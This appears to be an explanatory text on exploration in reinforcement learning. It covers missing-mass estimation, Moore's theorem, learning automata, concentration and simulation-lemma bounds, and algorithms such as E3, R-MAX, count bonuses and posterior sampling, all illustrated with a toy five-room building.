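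The 7% comes from taking each butterfly out of the collection in turn and treating it as the next one to arrive. That butterfly would be new exactly when its species appears only once in the collection, which is true of 7% of the butterflies.

The argument works if each observation is an independent draw, so that the butterfly taken out is like a fresh one, but an agent's observations are steps along a single path, and each depends on the one before. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) uses a "sticky" chain to show how badly the estimate can then fail. Suppose a building has 10,000 rooms, and at each step the agent has a 99% chance of staying where it is and otherwise moves to a random room. After 1,000 steps it has seen about 11 rooms, so the missing mass is about 99.9%. But it usually stays in a room for around 100 steps, so there is probably no room it has seen for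 exactly one step. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero, and the agent concludes that it has seen everything.

Their windowed version fixes this by also leaving out the observations just before and after the one being tested. To test whether the room at step 500 would have been new, the agent checks whether that room appears in the rest of the record. If the agent leaves out 300 steps on either side, the estimate in this example is about 0.9.

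The window has to be long compared with the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the agent's position stops depending on where it started. Pananjady and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of their estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the mixing time divided by the length of the record, regardless of the number of states. The mixing time in the example is between 50 and 200 steps, so a record of 1,000 steps is rather short.

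Even a good estimate of the missing mass applies only to the agent's present behaviour. In its 28 steps, the agent has seen A, B and C many times each, so it would estimate that nothing is missing. This is correct as long as it keeps walking on from B and C. If it started to toss a coin in every room to choose between walking and the door, it would eventually take the door in C and spend the rest of its time in the cellar. The share of its future time spent in unseen rooms would go from 0 to 100%, with no change to its record so far. (The theorem about the windowed estimate does not cover cases like this, because it assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other.) A missing mass near zero is therefore a poor reason to stop exploring.

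### Rooms that look alike

All these methods assume that the agent can see which state it is in. Kueffner and colleagues say that none of the approaches they discuss, including their own, applies otherwise.

A smaller building has a red larder and two grey rooms, X and Y, that look alike. Walking moves the agent between X and Y. The door in X leads back to X, and the door in Y leads to the larder. Both actions in the larder lead to X. Nothing happens by chance, but the agent can see only the colour of the room it is in. It starts in X, takes the door and sees grey, then walks and sees grey again. As far as it can tell, it has tried both actions in the grey room and both led back there. Using the proof for recognisable rooms, it would conclude that its map is complete, even though it is now in Y, where the door leads to the larder it has never seen.

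A more careful agent would try the door again after walking, and would find the larder. But another building could have a longer row of grey rooms in which only the last door works. However many times the agent walks before trying each door, there could be a row long enough that it would wrongly conclude it had seen everything.

Edward Moore proved a general version of this in 1956 for machines that have a finite number of states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each input, where the experimenter sees only the outputs. For any such machine and any experiment on it, a different machine would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell the two apart. Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that the transitions an experimenter has recorded could always be the whole of a small machine or part of a larger one. Observation can therefore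 set a lower bound on a system's number of states, but not an upper bound. Fields adds that the theorem doesn't prevent us from building models or using them to design experiments, only from claiming that a model is complete.

Moore's theorem also covers a building that changes its behaviour after a certain number of steps, because the same room before and after the change counts as two states that look alike.

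An agent does not always need to tell apart states that look alike. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) mentions a machine with two states that give the same output and always lead back to themselves. It behaves like a machine with one such state, so no experiment could show how many it has. For this reason, Rivest and Schapire say a robot has a perfect model when it can predict what it would sense after any sequence of actions, which it can do without counting states or telling identical rooms apart.

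### What a limit on the number of rooms buys

An agent that knows how many states there are can get such a model. Rivest and Schapire report that E. Mark Gold showed this in 1972 for a learner that can reset the machine to its starting state. Suppose the agent in the grey building knows that there are at most three rooms and can return to X whenever it likes. If two buildings with at most three rooms differ in what the agent would see, they differ within four moves. With two actions there are 16 sequences of four moves, so by trying each one from X, the agent can work out what it would see after any sequence of moves.

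The number of trips this method needs grows quickly with the limit on rooms. With a limit of 20 rooms instead of three, the agent would need to try every trip of 38 moves, about 275 billion in all. Better methods exist, but Dana Angluin proved in 1981 that no method can always avoid this growth. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) describes her argument, which uses "combination-lock" machines. Such a machine gives the same output at every step unless the learner makes one particular sequence of moves. With two actions and a combination of 20 moves, there are more than a million combinations, and a failed attempt gives no hint about the right one.

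### Learning without a reset

A robot in a real building usually can't reset itself to its starting point. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, found a way to do without resets. Their method uses a homing sequence, a series of actions that lets the agent work out its current state from what it has seen, whatever state it began in.

In the grey building, the agent can tell which room it is in after taking the door. From X or the larder, the door leads to X and the agent sees grey. From Y, it leads to the larder and the agent sees red. So whenever the agent takes the door and sees grey, it knows it is in X and can begin its next experiment there, much as if it had been reset.

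At first, the agent does not know which sequences have this property, but it can start with a guess and improve it. Suppose it guesses that walking will do. It always sees grey after a walk, so it believes it is in the same room each time. But when it then tries the door, it sometimes sees grey and sometimes red. In a building without chance, a single room could not give both results, so the guess was wrong. The agent can then try "walk, then door", which works. If it sees grey and then red, it is in the larder, and if it sees grey twice, it is in X.

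An agent may also have a wrong map and never run into a contradiction, like the agent that believed in a single grey room. Rivest and Schapire therefore give the agent a teacher. From time to time, the agent proposes a map, and if the map is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a sequence of actions whose result the map gets wrong. For the map with a single grey room, "walk, then door" is a counterexample. The agent then finds a correct description with any chosen probability below 1, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the longest counterexample. Rivest and Schapire describe their algorithms as the first provably effective ones for learning without a reset.

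The learner also needs the teacher to find out that its map is correct, which the teacher confirms by reporting that no counterexample exists. The environment can provide counterexamples too, because every failed prediction is one. But an agent that learns only from its failed predictions can never know whether more will follow.

In some environments, the learner doesn't need a teacher. Rivest and Schapire show this for "permutation" environments, in which no action ever takes two different states to the same state. Repeating any action eventually returns the robot to where it started, so there are no traps. One of their examples is a robot that can see the first bit of a 10-bit register, flip that bit, and rotate the register left or right. The register has 1,024 states, but everything the robot could ever sense depends only on the ten bits, and it can learn how each action changes them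 without visiting every state. They applied the same idea to an environment based on Rubik's Cube, which has about 10^19 states. Their program learned the environment's structure in about two minutes, on a computer of that era, after visiting roughly one state in 10^14.

The grey building is not a permutation environment, because the door leads to X from both X and the larder. Ron and Rubinfeld cover a wider class. Instead of a teacher, they give the learner an upper bound on the cover time, which is the number of random steps needed to have at least a one-half chance of visiting every state from any starting point. The learner first takes a random walk long enough that it has probably visited every state, then uses what it saw to plan its experiments. If the cover time is not too long, it can learn the machine exactly in a reasonable time.

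The learner has to be given this limit on the cover time because it has no efficient way to estimate the cover time on its own. A combination lock with a long combination has an enormous cover time, while a single room whose actions all lead back to it has a cover time of 1. The learner can't tell the two apart until it happens on the combination.

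## How many visits make an estimate reliable?

The agent estimates from ten tries that the walk from A reaches B 80% of the time. Statistics gives a limit on how far off such an estimate is likely to be. Theorists have used that limit to work out how wrong the agent's plans can be and how much experience it needs.

### The error in a whole row

The usual measure of error for a row of the table is the summed error, which adds up the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of each next state. If the walk from A really reached B 70% of the time and stayed in A 30% of the time, the summed error of the agent's row would be 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The maximum is 2, which occurs when the agent gives all the probability to rooms the action never reaches.

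Weissman and colleagues proved the standard bound in 2003, and Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, restate it. After n independent tries of an action with S possible next states, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\sum_{s'}\bigl|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\bigl((2^S-2)/\delta\bigr)}{n}}$$

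With five rooms and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the limit is about 1.13 after 10 tries and 0.11 after 1,000. After three tries it is above 2, so it gives no information.

The bound comes from looking at groups of rooms. If the agent overestimates its chance of landing in some group, say "B or D", by x, it must underestimate its chance of landing in the other rooms by x too. The summed error is therefore twice the largest overestimate for any group. Five rooms make 2^5 − 2 = 30 groups, excluding the empty group and the group of all five. For each group, the chance of an overestimate larger than x is at most e^(−2nx²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding the 30 bounds, setting the total equal to δ and solving for the summed error, 2x, gives the formula.

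The agent needs 100 times as many tries to be ten times as accurate, because n is under a square root. Lucky and unlucky tries only partly cancel. If the walk from A succeeds 80% of the time, the number of successes typically differs from 8 by about 1.3 in ten tries, and from 800 by about 13 in 1,000 tries. The difference is ten times larger, but the agent divides it by 100 times as many tries, so the typical error in its estimate falls from 0.13 to 0.013.

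Extra confidence takes far fewer additional tries than extra precision, because δ is inside a logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence raises the error limit after 1,000 tries only from 0.11 to 0.19. Covering all ten rows of the building at once with 95% confidence, by allowing each row a tenth of δ, raises it from 0.11 to 0.13.

A reliable estimate takes more tries when there are more possible states. With 10,000 rooms on the list, the limit after 1,000 tries is 3.7, which is useless because the summed error can never exceed 2. Getting the limit down to 0.1 takes about 1.4 million tries, compared with 1,300 for five rooms. Qian and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. When all S rooms are equally likely, the average summed error after many tries is about √(2(S−1)/πn), or 0.05 for five rooms and 1,000 tries. Their result contradicts a bound published in 2017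 that did not depend on the number of states. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) improves on the bound of Weissman and colleagues when there are many possible outcomes.

### From rows to values

Small errors in the agent's rows can add up when it plans over many steps. Kearns and Singh (2002) bounded this build-up with the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. If the error in every estimated probability and reward is at most on the order of (ε/NTG)², the value of any policy in the model is within ε of its value in the real environment. Here N is the number of states, T is the planning horizon and G is the most reward the agent can collect in T steps. With discounting, the horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards add at most ε to the value.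 For γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 46 steps.

To prove the lemma, Kearns and Singh separate rare transitions, those with probability at most β, from common ones. A path of T steps has at most a βNT chance of including a rare transition, so such paths add little to the value when β is small. For a common transition, an error of α multiplies the probability by a factor within 1 ± α/β. Over T steps this compounds to (1 ± α/β)^T, which stays close to 1 if α/β is small compared with 1/T. They set β = √α to keep both effects small, which is why the required accuracy is a square.

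The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so the squared accuracy requirement gives a fourth power in the number of tries needed. For the building, leaving out constants, that is (5 × 46 × 10 / 0.1)^4, or about 3 × 10^17 tries of each action, which is too many for a practical experiment. The result was still an advance because the number is finite and grows only polynomially, whereas earlier guarantees for general MDPs held only in the limit of infinite experience.

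For discounted rewards there is a shorter argument, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out before improving on it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, every row has a summed error of at most ε_T, and every reward estimate is off by at most ε_R. For a fixed policy, the gap between the true value of a state and its value in the model is

$$V-\hat V=(R-\hat R)+\gamma\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)\,\hat V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P\,\bigl(V(s')-\hat V(s')\bigr)$$

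The reward term is at most ε_R. The middle term is the cost of predicting the wrong next state. A summed error of ε_T means that the model sends ε_T/2 of the probability to the wrong places, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ), so this term is at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). The last term is the same kind of gap one step later. If Δ is the largest gap at any state, the last term is at most γΔ. Hence Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives

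$$\Delta\le\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound has one factor of 1/(1−γ) because a single wrong step can lose all the later reward, and another because the agent can go wrong at every step. With γ = 0.9, known rewards and ε_T = 0.11, roughly what 1,000 tries of every pair would give, the bound is 0.9 × 0.11 / 0.02 ≈ 4.95. No state can be worth more than 10, so the agent's values could still be off by about half the possible range.

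Lobel and Parr show that this overstates the damage. The argument lets another 5.5% of the probability go astray at every step, which after 20 steps makes 110%. In fact, at least 94.5% of whatever is still on track stays on track at each step, so at least 0.945^20, or 32%, is left after 20 steps. Their version of the bound is

$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

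which gives 3.3 in the same case. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because they construct an example that reaches it. A room pays 1 at every step forever, but the model includes a 5.5% chance per step of falling into a place like the cellar. The room is worth 10 and the model values it at 6.7. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from changing the objective a model learns from, since better analysis of the same error will not provide them.

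An agent that acts on its model can lose up to twice this amount, because the model may undervalue the best policy by Δ and overvalue a worse one by Δ, leading the agent to choose the worse one. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 with this bound would require a summed error of at most about 0.0011 in every row, which takes around 14 million tries of each of the ten pairs.

### How much experience near-optimal behaviour needs

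That is more accuracy than the agent needs for a single known reward, since planning uses only the average value of the next state, not every probability in the row. Theorists therefore study directly how long an agent takes to behave well. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, count the steps on which the agent's policy is worth at least ε less than the best policy from the same state. This count is called the sample complexity of exploration, and the poor steps it includes can happen at any time.

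Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the number of poor steps is

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\ln\frac1\delta$$

where S is now the number of states and A the number of actions. As an upper bound, this holds with probability 1 − δ for their algorithm, provided that each action has at most two possible next states and the algorithm knows which two. As a lower bound, it applies to every algorithm: for each one there is an environment in which it makes at least this many poor steps with probability at least δ. Without the two-outcome assumption, their upper bound is larger by roughly a factor of S.

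Every action in the building has at most two outcomes. With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a million steps at γ = 0.9 and a billion at γ = 0.99.

The factor SA is the number of state-action pairs, each of which the agent has to learn separately. The 1/ε² comes from the error shrinking with the square root of the number of visits, and the logarithm comes from requiring the bound to hold with high probability.

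An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows where the cube comes from. A room gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent stays in it with probability p. An error in p shifts the room's value by about |p̂ − p|/(1−γ)², so p has to be accurate to within ε(1−γ)². At the square-root rate, that would take 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) tries. But the error grows this much only if p is above γ, which means the agent nearly always stays. A nearly certain outcome takes fewer tries to estimate than a coin flip, and this removes one factor of 1/(1−γ), leaving the cube.

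The lower bound comes from a game that no algorithm can learn in fewer steps than the bound. In a choice room, all actions but one lead with equal chances to a good room, which gives a reward of 1 per step for a long time, or to a bad room, which gives none. The remaining action has a slightly better chance of reaching the good room, by 16ε(1−γ). Telling apart two coins that differ by x takes about 1/x² tosses, so finding that action takes about 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) tries of each. Before every choice, the agent also spends about 1/(1−γ) steps in a waiting room. If it is going to choose badly, all of those steps count as poor ones too, which adds another factor of 1/(1−γ).

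Better proofs have tightened these bounds considerably. For R-MAX, the best-case algorithm mentioned earlier, Strehl and colleagues proved a bound of S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶), or 50 billion steps for the same building. Much of the difference between that and a million steps comes from the analysis, so a large bound is weak evidence that learning is slow.

The definition is also lenient in that it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent that fell into the cellar early on would behave optimally from then on, since nothing it could do there matters. Kearns and Singh similarly note that with discounting, a learner can't make up for its "youthful mistakes", so the most one can ask is that it ends up acting well from its current state.

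### Planning for a reward that comes later

Sometimes an agent explores before it knows its goal. A robot might map a warehouse and only then receive its jobs. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formalized this setting. The agent first explores for a number of H-step episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, which can be any function with values in a fixed range, and must produce a policy within ε of the best one without collecting more data.

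Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, show that about S²A/ε² episodes are enough when the total reward per episode is at most 1. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and the number of episodes needed grows only logarithmically with episode length. For the five rooms and ε = 0.1, S²A/ε² is 5,000 episodes, not counting the logarithmic factors.

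S²A is the number of entries in the table (5 × 2 × 5 = 50 for the building), and the extra factor of S follows from the bound on rows. If the agent knows the reward, each row only has to give one accurate average. If the reward could be anything, any group of rooms could be valuable, so the agent needs an accurate probability of reaching each group. The summed error measures this accuracy, and the number of tries needed to keep the error small grows in proportion to S.

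The agent can avoid most of this extra sampling if it has a list of possible rewards. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) shows that a list of moderate size brings the main term back down by a factor of S. Lengthening the list adds few samples, since *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a bound in which the number of candidate rewards appears only inside a logarithm.

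Ridel and Cohen also prove a lower bound for the harder case in which transition probabilities can differ from one step of the episode to the next, as if the doors led to different rooms at different times of day. The agent then needs a separate table for every step. For rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound is S²AH³/ε² episodes, which matches the number an existing algorithm needs. For ten-step episodes and the same relative accuracy, the agent would need 50,000 episodes in the building instead of 5,000.

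Whether an agent should explore for all rewards at once depends on how many tasks it will face. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the number above which this takes less exploration than starting afresh for each task at roughly S, the number of states. Preparing for every possible reward would therefore save an agent a lot of exploration if it had 50 tasks in a building of five rooms, but would take far more than necessary if it had one task in a building of 10,000 rooms.

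### States that hardly any policy reaches

An agent can plan well for any reward without knowing every row. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* calls a state significant if some policy reaches it with at least a set probability, and requires data only on significant states. Suppose the building has an attic that no policy reaches in more than one episode in a thousand. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, a perfect plan for the attic would add at most 0.001 to the value.

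Lattimore and Hutter use the same idea with discounting. They set aside every state whose discounted number of visits under the agent's current policy is below ε(1−γ)/(4S). For the building, with ε = 0.1, this threshold is 0.0005 visits. Each visit can change the value by at most 10, so five such states together could change it by at most 0.025.

The average number of visits to a state can be a poor guide to how much the state matters. Zhang and colleagues give an example much like the cellar. At every step, the agent has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a state with no exit. In episodes of 1,000 steps, it spends about half a step per episode there on average, but only because it falls in during about one episode in a thousand and then stays for hundreds of steps. After 100 episodes, there is a 90% chance that it has never seen the state. Ignoring the state lowers the expected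 total reward by at most about 0.001 per episode, and recognising this allowed them to remove the dependence on episode length.

These arguments hold only if rewards are bounded. If one visit to the attic could give a reward of minus a million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of going there would dominate the plan. The arguments also apply only to states that no policy is likely to reach, which is a stronger condition than being unvisited. The larder has no visits after 28 steps, yet a policy of always taking the door in B would reach it on every lap. The agent can conclude that a state is hard to reach only if it has tried hard to get there or has that information from another source.

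### Why practice is often easier than the bounds

Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case bounds can be too conservative for the MDPs that arise in practice. The rooms are an example. Suppose the agent knows about the larder and plans to go round A, B and D, which makes room A worth 3.04. If the agent's estimated row for A-walk had a summed error of 0.11, with a 0.745 chance of reaching B instead of 0.8 and the rest staying in A, it would value A at 2.95. The error in value is 0.09, while the tight bound allows 3.3, and the best plan doesn't change. If the estimate gave the missing 0.055 probability to the cellar instead, the error would be about 0.6, still far below the bound.

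Part of the slack comes from the square-root rate, which suits outcomes as uncertain as a coin flip. If the agent had walked from B 1,000 times and always arrived in C, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the chance of any other outcome to 0.039 at 95% confidence, more than ten times the exact limit of 0.003 given earlier. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) replaced such intervals in statistical model checking with better ones and used each system's known structure, such as which transitions are possible. These changes cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100, with almost no extra computation. They also note that bounds on the summed error perform poorly when an action has many possible next states.

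Prior limits on value also help. In the refined bounds of Strehl and colleagues, a state-action pair drops out of the count if the agent knows from the start that the pair is worth clearly less than the best choice in that state. With the larder in its plan, the agent values walking on from C at 2.74. If it had been told that the door in C was worth at most 2, it would never need to open that door, and it would avoid the cellar without knowing the cellar existed.

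Other analyses depend on the gaps between actions, meaning how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state. The number of tries needed to tell two actions apart is proportional to 1/gap². In room A, walking is better than the door by 0.30, so 1/gap² is about 11, which is then multiplied by factors for the horizon. A worst-case bound with ε = 0.01 would use 10,000 instead of 11, because it has to allow for environments in which the best action is only slightly better than the next. Once ε is smaller than the smallest gap, reducing it further requires almost no additional tries, because the agent has already found the best action.

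The gaps determine how soon the agent could stop, but it has to learn the values to find out what they are.

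## How can an agent choose what to explore next?

The agent in the rooms will learn nothing about the doors in B and C until it opens them, so it needs a rule for when to leave its usual route. The simplest rule is to usually take the action that looks best, but occasionally pick one at random.

### Why random exploration fails

Choosing at random works quite well in the building. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it is in B takes the door half the time and soon finds the larder. Random choice works badly when an agent has to get many choices right in a row. In a corridor 20 steps long, for example, one of two actions at each step might move the agent forward while the other sends it back to the start, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A random attempt succeeds only if all 20 choices are right, a 1 in 2^20 chance, so random play needs about a million attempts.

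An agent that remembers which state-action pairs it has tried and heads for untried ones reaches the end of the corridor by its 21st attempt, because each failed attempt uses up one of the 20 wrong actions.

Most programs mix chance with what the agent has learned. Under the "ε-greedy" rule, for example, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. The rule ignores how much the agent already knows about each action. With ε at 10%, an agent that has learned the whole corridor still reaches the end in only 36% of its attempts (0.95^20), because it keeps trying actions it knows are wrong.

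*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a harder case. A boat starts in the top left corner of an N by N grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold a treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The boat can reach the chest only by going right at every step, and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. An agent that only maximizes expected reward never goes there, because the chest's average reward is zero and the moves right are penalized. Agents that add random actions need on the order of 2^N episodes, which is more than 10^15 for N = 50.

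An agent that explores only when its next step will teach it something also fails. Once it knows which action means "right" in the first square, going right again brings a small penalty and no new information, so it stops. It lacks what Osband and colleagues call "deep exploration", which means taking steps that teach nothing because they lead to a place where the agent can learn. Short-sighted agents have a similar problem in *LazyChain*, a test environment in *EUBRL* (2025), where every move along a chain of states carries a penalty of 1 and the agent can avoid the penalty forever by doing nothing.

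The exponential growth also appears in experiments. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that a standard learning method without an added incentive to explore could not solve the boat problem beyond a depth of about 14 in 100,000 episodes. A method that favoured actions with uncertain values reached the chest at a depth of 250 in 99 of 100 runs, given a million episodes.

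### Known and unknown states

Kearns and Singh's E3 algorithm ("explicit explore or exploit") avoids the problem by having the agent plan its way to states it knows too little about. It divides states into those the agent knows, those it has visited but does not yet know, and those it has never visited. A state is known once the agent has tried every action there often enough for reliable estimates, with the required number of tries given by the simulation lemma.

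In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it plans with a simplified model that keeps the known states and replaces all others with a single invented state that has no exit. It uses this model to make an exploitation plan and an exploration plan. For the exploitation plan, the invented state gives no reward, so the agent looks for the most reward it can collect among the known states. For the exploration plan, only the invented state gives reward, so the agent looks for the actions most likely to take it out of the known states. It follows the exploitation plan if that plan's value is close enough to the best possible, and otherwise it explores.

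Suppose a room in the building counts as known once the agent has tried each action there twice. Then A is the only known room, because the agent has not tried the doors in B and C. Staying in A earns no reward, so the agent explores by walking to B, where the door is the action it has tried least.

Kearns and Singh prove that either the exploitation plan is nearly optimal or the exploration plan has a guaranteed minimum chance of reaching an unknown state. The value of the best policy in the real environment comes partly from paths that stay among known states and partly from paths that leave them. If the paths that stay account for all but a small amount α of the value, the exploitation plan is nearly optimal. Otherwise, the paths that leave must contribute at least α. No path's return can exceed some maximum G, so the best policy leaves with a probability of at least α/G, and the exploration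 plan leaves with at least the same probability. In the building, the best policy has a value of 3.04 from A, staying in A has a value of 0 and G is 10, so the chance of getting out must be at least 30%, and is actually close to 100%. The agent can't explore forever, because each visit to an unknown state brings that state closer to being known.

The agent can apply the test for when to exploit only if it knows how good the best policy is. Kearns and Singh first assume that it does, then show how to remove the assumption. An agent with this knowledge can stop exploring early. If it had learned A, B and the larder, it would know that its laps were as good as anything in the building and would have no reason to open the door in C.

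### R-MAX: one plan instead of two

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, merge the two plans into one. Their agent always follows the best plan in its model, but the model is deliberately too rosy about anything the agent has not tried enough. It works as follows:

1. The agent marks every pair as unknown. In its model, an unknown pair leads to an invented state that pays the maximum reward at every step, forever.
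2. It works out the best policy for this model and follows it.
3. It records each result. When a pair has been through m tries, the agent marks it as known, replaces its row with the observed frequencies and rewards, and plans again.

With discounting, the agent values an unknown pair at the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ, or 10 for a maximum of 1 and γ = 0.9. It needs to replan only when a pair becomes known, which can happen at most ten times in the building.

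Like E3, this agent either earns nearly as much as possible or has a fair chance of learning something. Leaving aside small errors in the known rows, the model never underestimates what a policy can earn, so the plan's value in the model is at least the best policy's real value. The plan's value in the model can be wrong only because of paths that reach an unknown pair. If the probability of such paths over the planning period is below α/R, where R is the maximum average reward per step, the plan earns within α of its value in the model and is therefore nearly optimal. If the probability is higher, the agent has a good chance of trying an unknown pair. The agent doesn't need to know which case it is in. With m = 2, the building's ten pairs allow 20 such tries in all, and the agent has already used eight.

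The argument also holds in two-player games, which Brafman and Tennenholtz mainly studied. There, an opponent may be able to stop an agent that has decided to explore from reaching unknown pairs. If this happens to an R-MAX agent, the agent stays among pairs it models correctly and earns about what it expected.

The agent has to know the maximum reward in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz believe it could start with a guess and raise it whenever it receives a larger reward, but say this needs a more rigorous justification. Their proof also requires m to be at least (4NTR/ε)³, where N is the number of states and T is the number of steps the best policy needs for its average reward to settle. For five rooms, T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is eight billion tries per pair. Strehl and colleagues derive smaller thresholds, but anyone who runs the algorithm on a problem like this would pick a small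 m.

### R-MAX in the five rooms

Let m be 2 and the maximum reward 1. After its 28 steps the agent is in A. It knows both actions in A and the walks from B and C, but the doors in B and C are unknown and therefore worth 10 each. The value of A follows from that of B:

$$V(A)=0.9\,[0.8\times 10+0.2\,V(A)]\quad\Rightarrow\quad V(A)\approx 8.78$$

The door in A is worth only 0.9 × 8.78 ≈ 7.90, so the agent walks. In B, the door is worth 10 and walking on to C is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, so the agent takes the door, enters the larder and collects a reward of 1.

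It now has a new room with two untried actions, and the door in B needs a second try. The table shows how the agent's choice in B develops, with the estimate for the walk from A held at 0.8 for simplicity:

| Stage | Walk on from B | Door in B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first visit to the larder | 9.1 | 10 | Door |
| After two visits | 9.1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | Door |
| After four visits | 9.1 | 7.47 | Walk on to C |

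After two visits, the agent knows where the door in B leads, but it has tried each of the larder's actions only once, so it still values the larder at 10. After four visits, it knows that both actions lead to A. If it then settled on the larder loop for good, B would be worth 3.46, but the agent still values the door in C at 10, which makes walking on worth 9.1. The 7.47 in the table is higher than 3.46 because it is the value of one more trip to the larder followed by a trip to C.

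The agent therefore leaves the best loop in the building to learn about the one door it has not opened. If every walk from A succeeds, it reaches C 14 steps after it starts exploring. At C, the door is worth 10 and walking is worth 7.19, so the agent will take the door. A later section covers what happens next.

### Bonuses that shrink with the count

R-MAX makes no use of a pair's results until it has m of them. Strehl, Li and Littman (2006), in *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees*, compare it with a method that uses every result immediately and adds a bonus for inexperience:

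$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′, and β sets the size of the bonus. An untried state-action pair starts at the maximum value, as in R-MAX. The square root makes the bonus shrink at the same rate as the error in an estimate, so the bonus stays roughly as large as the error it is meant to cover.

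Suppose one action is worse than another by 0.5 and β is 1. If we ignore any bonuses further along the path, the agent will stop favoring the worse action after about four tries, when its bonus has fallen to 0.5. R-MAX with m = 1,000 would treat the action as worth the maximum for all 1,000 tries.

Because the bonus is part of the value, it spreads backwards through the plan. A large bonus on the door in B raises the value of B, which raises the value of walking there from A, so the agent will take several steps to reach a pair it has rarely tried. Strehl and colleagues also found that the agent can update the value of only the pair it has just tried, instead of solving the whole model at every step. The guarantee on the number of poor choices stays the same up to constant and logarithmic factors.

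The method needs a count for every state-action pair and a sensible β. If β is too small, a few unlucky results can make the agent give up on a good action, and if it is too large, the agent wastes time on bad ones. Osband and colleagues add that calculating bonuses separately for each state can make exploration much less efficient. For a 20-step plan, the agent would add up 20 bonuses, as if it could have been unlucky at every step at once.

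### Acting on a random guess

*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) names optimism and posterior sampling as the two main approaches to balancing exploration and reward. In posterior sampling, the agent samples one complete environment from its posterior, works out the best policy for it, and follows that policy for a whole episode before updating the posterior and sampling again. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) describes this procedure for MDPs.

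Suppose the agent has the floor plan and knows the reward in each room. It believes that the door in B always leads to the same room, and that each of the five rooms is equally likely. The door leads to the larder in a fifth of the buildings the agent draws, and the agent takes the door whenever it draws one of those. It should therefore find the larder in about five episodes on average. After that, the door leads to the larder in every building it draws.

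The agent has to keep the same guess for a whole episode. In the boat problem, the chest holds treasure in half of the agent's guesses, so the agent heads for the chest in about half of its episodes and can expect to learn the best policy within 2N episodes. An optimistic agent needs at most N. If the agent drew a new guess at every step, in a grid of depth 20 it would have to draw treasure 20 times in a row to reach the chest, and the odds of that are again 1 in a million.

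*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) restates the lemma that explains why posterior sampling works. If the true environment was drawn from the agent's prior, then, given the agent's record, the sampled environment has the same distribution as the true one. The best achievable return is therefore the same, on average, in both. So if, on average, the agent's policy falls short of the best, it must earn less in the true environment than in the sampled one. That means the sample was wrong about somewhere the policy went, and the agent now has data from there to correct the error.

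Regret is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with one that follows the best policy from the start. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* proves a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) gives near-optimal worst-case bounds for an algorithm that runs without episodes, but the bounds hold only if the agent can get from any state to any other.

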